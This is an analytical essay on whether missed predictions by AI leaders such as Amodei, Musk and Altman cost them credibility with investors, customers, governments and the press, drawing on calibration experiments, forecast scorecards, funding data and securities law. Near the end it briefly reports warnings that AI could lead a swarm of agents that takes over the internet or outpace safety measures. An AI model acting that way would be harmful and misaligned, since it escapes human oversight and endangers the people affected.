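Psychologists can change one condition at a time, which is rarely possible with companies. Tenney and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, ran two experiments on how people judge witnesses. Witnesses lost more credibility for an error when they had been confident about it than when they hadn't. After an error, the less confident witness could even seem more credible.

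In two further experiments in *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)* (MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney, 2008), participants chose between opposing witnesses to a car accident. Neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom they believed. They preferred the well-calibrated witness, who was confident about things that were true and hesitant about things that weren't. Adults seem to have learned this skill, because *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* found that five- and six-year-olds considered confidence and accuracy but not calibration.

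These results suggest that an AI leader who hedges a prediction will lose less trust if it fails. Altman hedged when he presented OpenAI's goals, so he should lose less trust by missing them than someone who had promised success. But this only applies among people who heard the hedge, and press reports left out much of his caution.

Listeners also need to find out that a forecast was wrong before they can punish the forecaster for it. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) found that confidence helped accurate advisers, while confident but inaccurate ones received little credibility. When participants could not learn how accurate an adviser had been, or had to pay to find out, they went back to trusting the confident adviser. These results give some support to both sides of the argument about AI, because people do punish misplaced confidence when they are shown the evidence,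 but few will look for it themselves. To check Amodei's claim about Anthropic's code, Greenblatt had to talk privately with the company's employees.

Speakers seem to anticipate the punishment. In the experiment in *Fool Me Once* (Cooper, Hamman and Weber, 2020), one participant led a joint investment in which followers also had money at stake, and knew how well it was likely to pay. Investing was often better for the leader than for the followers, so the leader was tempted to recommend it too often. But to stay credible, leaders held back some recommendations that could have made them money, as models of reputation predict.

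Tenney and colleagues tested college students, and no one in a laboratory experiment has to raise money for a company. People may also judge a stranger's account of a car accident more coolly than they judge the chief executive of a company whose shares they own. So the experiments are better evidence of which conditions matter than of how large the penalty would be.

### The conditions for a penalty

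Some misses might bring heavy penalties because the outcome is audited and comes soon after the forecast or target is set, the number is fixed in advance, and the recipient loses money.

| Prediction | Who establishes the outcome | Interval | Fixed in advance | Receiver who loses money | Measured cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual earnings | auditors | about half a year | earnings per share | shareholders | less influence on prices; more dismissals when results are poor |
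| Product launch | customers can see it | varies | a date | shareholders | 5.25% of market value once the company announces the delay |
| 2020 emissions target | mostly the company | often years | a percentage and a date | hardly anyone directly | none detected |

The emissions targets show that a fixed number and date are not enough. Earnings forecasts differ from those targets in all three other features, so this comparison alone can't show which of the three is responsible.

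Other evidence partly separates them. It is strongest for the ability to check the outcome, because Rogers and Stocken found more bias where checking was harder, and experiments by Sah and her co-authors found more trust in confident advisers when there was no feedback. An audit can make an outcome checkable, but customers waiting for a product can do so just as well.

The evidence on short intervals is weaker. Rogers and Stocken found that managers' forecasts were more optimistic when made further ahead, and most studies in the 2009 review found that investors respond more to short-term forecasts. But short-term forecasts contain more bad news, which investors respond to strongly anyway. This fits the earlier calculation that a delay of a few years weakens the deterrent much less than a low chance of detection does.

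People who lose money when a forecast or target is missed have a reason to keep checking. Analysts study earnings because their clients trade on them, whereas most of the people harmed by missed emissions targets have no dealings with the company. No study here isolates the effect of having money at stake, though, and shareholders who lose money on a late product may be reacting to the lost sales rather than the broken promise.

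### What AI predictions have in common with these cases

None of the AI predictions has all four features:

| Prediction | Who establishes the outcome | Interval | Fixed in advance | Receiver who loses money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: 90 percent of code | outsiders for all code; Anthropic for its own | 3–6 months | a percentage, but not whose code | students and employers, more than investors |
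| Zuckerberg: most Llama code | Meta | 12–18 months | more than half | hardly anyone |
| OpenAI: research intern | OpenAI | 11 months | a month, but no test | investors, indirectly |
| Anthropic: powerful AI | users, after a release | about two years | abilities, but several deadlines | investors, and taxpayers if governments act on it |
| OpenAI: automated researcher | OpenAI, so far | 29 months | a month, but no test | investors who pay for computing power |

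Amodei's forecast about code most resembles an earnings forecast, because it had a percentage and a short deadline. The worldwide version was also easy to check. But people who chose a career or a hiring plan because of the forecast had no investment in Anthropic to withdraw. The miss also couldn't affect a public share price, because Anthropic's shares only began trading in November 2026, more than a year after the deadline.

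OpenAI's intern goal was more like an emissions target because the company reported on its own progress, although OpenAI published far more than most companies did about their emissions. More money depends on its automated researcher goal than on any of the other predictions, but the goal's definition is one of the least settled. Investors would therefore have good reason to punish a miss in March 2028, but they might not be able to agree that OpenAI had missed.

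Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI resembles a product launch, because customers will know without an audit if no released system can do what Anthropic described. A company could still say that it had built such a system and was holding it back for safety reasons, which would be harder to check and might be true.

A missed earnings forecast is easier to interpret than a missed prediction of automated AI research, because managers forecast earnings every year and investors know roughly how large an honest error is. Nobody has automated AI research before, so a miss of two years might indicate dishonesty, poor judgement or nothing at all. Software launches are a better comparison in this respect, and almost half of the products in one sample were more than three months late.

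Investors' losses also depend on revenue rather than directly on the predictions. A shareholder in Anthropic might not mind that AI wrote 80 percent of the code instead of the predicted 90 if customers kept paying. Anthropic will now face the usual investor pressure over its accounts, but that pressure will apply to its predicted dates only as far as revenue depends on them. It could link its predictions to its finances more closely by publishing, with each prediction about research automation, the sales or costs it expects as a result.

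AI leaders get much more attention than companies with emissions targets. Several journalists and amateur graders checked Amodei's forecast within months, while the press covered only three of 88 missed emissions targets. AI leaders are therefore less able to drop a prediction unnoticed, but the people who notice a miss aren't necessarily the ones who decide whether to invest in the company, buy its products or work for it.

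## What missed predictions have cost AI leaders

Amodei's deadline for AI to write 90 percent of the code passed in September 2025, so people have had more than a year to react to the miss. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, also missed his own deadline for AI smarter than any human. Journalists and critics held these misses against both men. It is much harder to find an investor, customer, job applicant or government that did.

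### Press coverage

In the first week of September 2025, a few days before Amodei's deadline, The Information ran a column headlined "Why Anthropic's Coding Prediction Hasn't Panned Out". It reported the F that Claude gave the forecast and quoted Rahul Sonwalkar, who runs the AI start-up Julius AI. He said he wouldn't be surprised if AI was writing or drafting 90 percent of front-end code, which runs the parts of a website or app that users see, but he thought its share of the code behind the scenes was much lower.

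Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of AI companies, thinks this kind of checking is rare. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026), he complains that technology reporters usually repeat chief executives' predictions without looking up their earlier ones, while political reporters question motives all the time. His main example is a report in The Information that passed on Musk's forecasts about humanoid robots without evaluating them. The same publication had checked Amodei's forecast a year earlier, so whether a leader faces hard questions may depend mostly on which reporter writes the story.

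Marcus names two journalists who did challenge AI leaders, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist* and Ronan Farrow of *The New Yorker*. Others have challenged Musk's predictions. A few weeks before the end of 2025, Gizmodo pointed out that he was predicting human-level AI by 2026, when the year before he had predicted it by 2025. Molla noted in *Musk says Tesla will be one of first companies to reach AGI* that "about two years ago" he had also promised it within two years.

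Journalists sometimes give credit too. In December 2025, Amodei told Fortune that Anthropic's revenue might well pass OpenAI's within a year. By June 2026, with six months of that year left, Fortune (2026) was calling that section of its article "prophetic".

### Musk's moving deadline

Musk has made the same kind of prediction several times:

| When Musk spoke | What he predicted | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
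| 2022 | artificial general intelligence | 2029 |
| April 2024 | AI "smarter than any one human" | around the end of 2025 |
| Late 2025 | artificial general intelligence | 2026 |
| August 2026 | AI superhuman at "anything digital" | end of 2027 |

Marcus says that in August 2026 Musk essentially repeated his 2024 prediction and quietly moved the date. That is mostly fair, though the new version leaves out physical work. Musk expected to wait about 20 months in April 2024 and about 16 in August 2026, so his expected wait shrank by only four months over 28 months. But the date he gave in 2022 has not yet passed, and if AI can do all digital work by 2029, his first prediction will have been right and his later ones too early.

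Critics have repeatedly challenged Elon Musk to bet on his predicted dates. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, challenged his 2029 prediction. In 2024 Marcus, in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, offered to bet $1 million that human-superior AGI would not arrive by the end of 2025, and an investor, Damion Hankejh, proposed raising the bet to $10 million. According to Marcus, the Wall Street Journal asked Musk's staff about the offer and got no reply. Marcus made another $1 million offer in 2026 and again heard nothing.

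Someone who is 60 percent sure of a prediction expects to gain $200,000 from an even bet of $1 million. That is a good bet for most people, but Musk would hardly notice the money. Accepting would also have forced him to agree on a resolution criterion and given his critics an undeniable miss if he lost. Someone who was exaggerating would refuse for that reason, but an honest billionaire might ignore the offer because he was busy. Marcus himself wrote that he wouldn't take the bet in Musk's place. The refusals are therefore weak evidence of what Musk believes, but they show that he could ignore the offers without obvious consequences.

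Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, did accept a bet with Marcus on ten tasks, with agreed odds, judges and a deadline at the end of 2027. Marcus says a task counts if AI could feasibly do it at modest cost, such as $1 million of computing power and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody has built the system. The two men left out robotics so that the result wouldn't depend on unpredictable advances in hardware.

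### Scorecards

Since 2026 anyone who wants a quick verdict on AI leaders' predictions has been able to look one up. On 4 September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed eleven forecasts, with verdicts on five of them. The only hit was a prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had made in a bet. The four misses were:

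- Amodei's forecast about code
- Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025
- a 2016 claim by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years

Each entry gives the rule for grading the forecast, links to dated evidence and records any changes to the verdict. Two AI models, DeepSeek V4 and Grok, check the verdicts blind. Grok is made by Musk's company, xAI.

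The ledger's headline figure, that 20 percent of settled forecasts came true, isn't very informative. The five settled forecasts came from five different people, so the figure can't show whether any of them is generally reliable. The ledger's compilers also look for "the loudest public predictions", which are likely to be bolder than average and so to miss more often. The list omits Zuckerberg's forecast for Meta and OpenAI's intern goal, the two predictions with the best claim to have come true. It also omits Anthropic's expectation of powerful AI.

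On 15 August the AI Forecast Ledger had twelve forecasts, including an open one about AI agents earning revenue. Three weeks later, that one was missing from the scorecard. There may be a good reason, but deletions from a record of other people's forecasts need an explanation, because missed forecasts can disappear in the same way.

The annual State of AI Report (2026) grades its own predictions. Each edition ends with about ten predictions that name an event, a threshold and a deadline within roughly a year. The next edition marks each one as a hit, a partial or a miss, with a one-line reason. The writers promise never to edit the original wording or quietly change a verdict.

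They have graded 69 predictions since 2018:

| | Hits | Partials | Misses | Hit rate | Hit rate with half credit for partials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years | 33 | 13 | 23 | 48% | 57% |
| Made in 2025 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 20% | 45% |

This record gives some support to the guess, used in many of the calculations above, that honest forecasters miss 40 percent of their deadlines. The State of AI writers missed 33 percent outright, or 52 percent if partly correct predictions count as misses. They deliberately choose events that would be surprising, as AI leaders often do, and have little obvious reason to lie about their forecasts.

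They also find that they are wrong about timing more often than about direction. In 2023, for instance, they predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year. They counted this as a miss, although it came true later, because they think a forecast must be able to be wrong about timing. By this rule, Amodei's forecast about code would also be a miss, however close Anthropic came in 2026.

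The report still makes forecasts despite its misses, and the 2026 edition added nine predictions for 2027. It even advertises its record, pointing out that nobody checks most commentary of this kind. Candour about mistakes helps sell the report because its readers want good forecasts. A table of the chief executive's mistakes would do much less to attract customers to Anthropic or OpenAI, since those customers want good models.

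### Funding after a miss

*Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) lists the funding rounds Anthropic announced before and after Amodei's deadline. Its publisher, AllMind, is a financial software company that uses Anthropic's models among others. The revenue figures are run-rates, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year.

| Announced | Raised | Valuation | Revenue run-rate | Valuation per dollar of run-rate |
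|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March 2025 | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | about $1 billion, at the start of the year | about $61 |
| 2 September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | over $5 billion | under $37 |
| 12 February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | $14 billion | $27 |
| 28 May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | over $47 billion | under $21 |

Amodei made the forecast a week after Anthropic's March 2025 funding round, and its deadline passed eight days after the September round. Investors in the next round could easily have known that he had missed, and they still invested at twice the September valuation. By the following May, the company was worth more than five times as much as in September.

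The table can't show that the miss cost nothing, because Anthropic's run-rate rose more than ninefold between September 2025 and May 2026, easily enough to hide a penalty. If investors had trusted Amodei less because of the miss and cut the February valuation by 5 percent, the company would have been valued at $380 billion instead of $400 billion, and no outsider could have told the difference.

The decline in what investors pay for each dollar of revenue, shown in the last column, is not evidence of a penalty either. The ratio was already falling steeply before the deadline, and it usually falls as a company grows and has less room to keep multiplying its sales.

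Large private investors also depend less on public predictions than other people do, because they can ask to see accounts, customer contracts and unreleased products before they invest. In the model by Gropp and colleagues, investors who do their own research rely less on what a manager says. An investor who saw Claude's share of Anthropic's code climbing towards half may reasonably have seen Amodei's missed prediction as good news that came later than he had said.

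In June 2026, less than six months after Musk's end-of-2025 deadline passed, SpaceX raised $75 billion in a share offering that valued it at $1.765 trillion. AllMind calculates that this valuation was 94.5 times the company's 2025 revenue. But buyers were also investing in SpaceX's rocket and satellite businesses, and there is no way to tell how much of what they paid reflected Musk's views on AI.

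Investors have some influence over Anthropic because it will have to raise more money, though probably not this year. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a blogger's reading of the company's share-offering documents, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that it still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. It had also committed to buy about $800 billion of computing power.

Shareholders can't easily vote Amodei out either. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company that the co-founders organised gets 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. A trust whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic generally chooses the majority of the board. Shareholders who lose confidence in Amodei's dates can sell, so the share price is the natural place to look for a penalty.

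### A test with share prices

Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, and the deadlines for at least two of its predictions will pass early in 2027. Amodei's Davos forecast about software engineering expires in January, and Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI expires soon afterwards. The obvious test is whether Anthropic's shares fall relative to those of similar companies when a deadline passes.

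One missed prediction won't show much about whether misses lower a company's share price. If the shares typically move by 3.5 percent a day for unrelated reasons, then on about one day in 15 they would fall by chance by at least 5.25 percent, the average loss for late products. To detect a penalty of 2 percent with reasonable confidence, researchers would need about a dozen misses. At the rate Anthropic has been making major predictions, that would take around ten years even if all of them missed.

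Share price changes at the deadline may also understate the cost of a missed prediction, because the miss is seldom news by then. If investors can see in November that a January prediction will miss, the share price will have adjusted before January. A sudden fall would be more likely after an unexpected admission or an outside measurement, so researchers should examine those days as well.

A better test would measure how investors react to the next prediction. Hutton and Stocken found that share prices respond more strongly to forecasts from companies with accurate forecasting records. If Anthropic announces a new date for automated research after missing an old one, researchers could compare the price movement with those that followed earlier announcements of similar importance. A smaller response would suggest that investors had begun to trust the company's predictions less. This test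 works even if the miss itself was good news for the business.

A prediction market on the milestone itself would help. Suppose the market's probability of powerful AI by a certain date usually rises ten points when Anthropic says it expects to succeed, but only four when it says so after a missed prediction. That would be fairly direct evidence of lost trust, without most of the noise in the share price.

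Mowshowitz reports that prediction markets lowered Anthropic's expected value by about 4 percent after it announced third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, which was disappointing even though it was 45 percent higher than three months before. At a valuation near $2 trillion, that is a drop of about $80 billion. Nobody appears to have reported a comparable drop after a missed date for research automation.

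### Customers, recruits, governments and the public

Customers mostly bought more from Anthropic after September 2025 rather than punishing it. AllMind cites a November 2025 survey of 495 decision-makers at US companies, which put Anthropic's share of corporate spending on language models at 40 percent, up from 12 percent in 2023. Menlo Ventures, which ran the survey, is an investor in Anthropic, but the rise in Anthropic's revenue also suggests that customers bought more.

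When growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, Mowshowitz blamed unpopular models, worries about how long Anthropic kept customers' data and strong competition from OpenAI. He also mentioned claims that customers use less AI in summer. These explanations all concern what customers were buying. A company can test a coding tool on its own software within days, so it has little reason to care what Amodei expected a year earlier. An employer deciding how many programmers to hire over the next five years has more reason to care, but no published survey seems to have asked whether missed dates changed such plans.

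There also seems to be no survey of recruits. Anthropic warns investors that it might fail to keep important staff (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*), but almost every company says this. Laboratories could learn more by asking candidates who turned down an offer whether they doubted the company's timetable.

Governments imposed severe penalties on Anthropic in 2026, for reasons unrelated to forecasting. In February President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose. In June a government directive on exports led Anthropic to withdraw its two strongest models from all customers for 18 days. These cases suggest that governments are willing to act against an AI company, but they don't seem to regard a missed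 prediction as a reason to do so.

It is equally hard to find an official document stating that a government relied on a leader's date, or stopped relying on one after a miss. Marcus claimed in an earlier post, *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, that the United States had built its "entire national policy" around the expectation of human-level AI in the near term. If he were right, misses would have serious consequences whether or not they hurt the forecasters. But this is his own judgement, and governments also want chips, data centres and power stations for reasons that don't depend on any particular date.

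Almost 49 percent of US adults now use AI chatbots, up from 33 percent two years ago, according to TechSpot's *We've all been too ambitious* (2026). This growth doesn't show whether the public trusts AI leaders' predictions, because people can use a chatbot every day and still disbelieve everything its maker says about 2028. A survey could test the effect of missed predictions by showing one group a leader's new prediction on its own and another group the same prediction with the leader's record, then asking both how likely it is to come true.

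### Admitting mistakes

TechSpot's headline quotes a remark that Altman made in August 2026. It is the closest that the head of a leading AI company has come to a general admission of error, but it is a weak admission. Altman named no missed prediction of his own in the remark, and "we've all" spreads the responsibility widely. He also seems to have been talking about how slowly people adopt AI, since the headline reports him saying that old habits are delaying the transition.

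About a week later, in an interview that Marcus discusses, Altman said he now thought the world might be on a short path to superintelligence, which he hadn't believed a year earlier. The two statements are compatible if models are improving faster than he expected and people are changing their habits more slowly, but together they make it harder to tell whether he has become more or less optimistic overall.

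There is no sign that anyone rewarded Altman for the August remark. Marcus was soon calling Altman's statements in the interview "whoppers" and reminding readers of his earlier claims about GPT-5. Candour may still help a leader's reputation, because Altman's admission was vague and gave listeners little to reward. In the study of withdrawn earnings forecasts, the managers who gained credibility had cancelled a specific number.

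*AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, revised his forecast more specifically, moving his own expected dates back. Marcus responded with a mocking headline, but he also cited Kokotajlo as support, writing that "even Kokotajlo, known for his aggressive timelines", now agreed with him. Such an admission can raise a forecaster's standing among people who disagree with him and still embarrass those who agreed. AI companies may worry more about embarrassing those who agreed, since that group includes their investors.

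If missed predictions hurt AI leaders, we would expect leaders to speak more carefully after making one. Amodei may have done so. In March 2025 he said "I think we'll be there". In his Davos forecast in January 2026, by Nolan's account, he spoke only of what might happen. In September 2026 he warned that within six to twelve months AI "could" be capable of leading a swarm of agents that takes over the internet, according to Ortutay. Journalists chose some of those words, so the change in tone may be partly theirs. Advocates of scoring feared that he might stop naming dates, but he has not.

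Musk, by contrast, has become less cautious, whatever his missed 2024 prediction cost him. He called that prediction a "guess" and added "probably", but in 2026 he wrote that AI "will be able to" do anything digital.

### Predictions in a share prospectus

A leader who exaggerates in an interview mostly risks criticism, but the same exaggeration in a prospectus can lead to a lawsuit. US law lets people who buy shares in a public offering sue if the documents contain an important falsehood, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

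The safe harbour for forward-looking statements, part of the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, gives companies that are already listed some protection from private lawsuits over their forecasts. Investors generally can't win such a lawsuit if the company labelled the statement as a forecast and gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if they can't prove that the speaker knew it was false.

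The safe harbour does not cover statements made in connection with an initial public offering. Congress excluded these because investors know least about a company that has never had to publish regular accounts. Anthropic's filing describes such an offering, with no earlier public market for the shares, so the company could not rely on the safe harbour for any predictions in the filing.

Even so, a prediction in a prospectus isn't illegal just because it turns out wrong. The Supreme Court said in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion can mislead investors if it contains a false fact, or if the company leaves out what it knows about the basis for the opinion. An insincere opinion is itself a false statement about what the company believes. Courts also take clear warnings into account. These rules are meant to separate lies and careless claims from honest bad luck, a distinction that can't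 be made by counting missed predictions.

Lawsuits can also produce evidence to tell them apart. If a case gets far enough, the investors' lawyers can demand internal emails, budgets and estimates. A company that told investors to expect automated research in 2028 while planning for 2032 would have to explain the difference. This works a little like the sealed estimates described earlier, but it takes years and happens only when shareholders have lost enough money to sue.

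The damages may still be too small to deter exaggeration on their own. If an exaggerated date raises the proceeds of an offering by $3 billion, and investors have a one-in-five chance of proving it and recovering that amount, the company's expected payment is $0.6 billion. That leaves an expected gain of $2.4 billion, before legal fees and lost trust. Executives may worry more about personal liability, since those who sign the offering documents can also be sued.

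Legal risk also encourages companies to avoid dates. Anthropic announced its confidential draft S-1 in June 2026 under a rule that allows only a bare notice, and the announcement gave neither the number of shares nor the price. Its October filing discusses research automation at length, but the passages that journalists have quoted contain no deadlines. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the filing as saying that Claude already writes much of Anthropic's code and is doing a growing portion of both its coding and its research.

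Mowshowitz summarises the core business plan in the filing as "closing the loop", which means getting AI to improve AI, and says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails. Ortutay reports Anthropic's warning that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. Investors can learn from these passages that Anthropic is counting on faster research, but almost nothing about when it expects this to happen. Amodei had put a date on a related warning only a month before, outside the prospectus.

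Some observers suspected that Anthropic's talk of acceleration was a sales pitch. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, reports that people questioned the timing of the company's June post about AI building AI, which came days after the draft filing. That suspicion hurt Anthropic's reputation slightly. But the post also contained the first properly described measurement of how much code Claude was writing, so the company was giving outsiders better evidence just when it had the strongest reason to impress them.

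Anthropic named Amodei's reputation among the risks to its business, which was the headline of Nolan's October article. The company evidently thinks investors could lose money if people stopped trusting him, although risk sections list almost anything that could go wrong and this one ran to more than 90 pages. Now that the shares are listed, the safe harbour can cover his future predictions if they come with proper warnings, so the legal deterrent will be weaker in 2027 than during the offering.

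### Anthropic's expectation of powerful AI

In early December 2026, Anthropic's prediction that powerful AI would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027 was still unresolved. The company does not appear to have announced that such a system exists, withdrawn the date or published a test for deciding whether the prediction has come true.

The prediction looks more likely than it did a year ago, because AI has already solved mathematics problems that people had failed to solve for decades. Greenblatt made his 6 percent estimate in November 2025, before those results, and would have good reason to raise it now.

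The rest of Anthropic's description is harder to meet. The system has to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including experimental sciences where progress depends on slow physical work, and handle tasks lasting days or weeks. In October, OpenAI's agents finished without help only about a third of tasks lasting four to eight hours. That figure is an average over everyday work at another company, and the best unreleased models may do much better, but progress would have to be very fast to reach reliable work over several weeks within a few months.

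In September, Amodei gave a range of six to twelve months, or March to September 2027, which suggests that he still expects something of this size that year. If powerful AI arrives in the second half of 2027, Anthropic will have missed one of its published dates and met another. Thousands of public shareholders will have to decide for the first time whether that matters to them.
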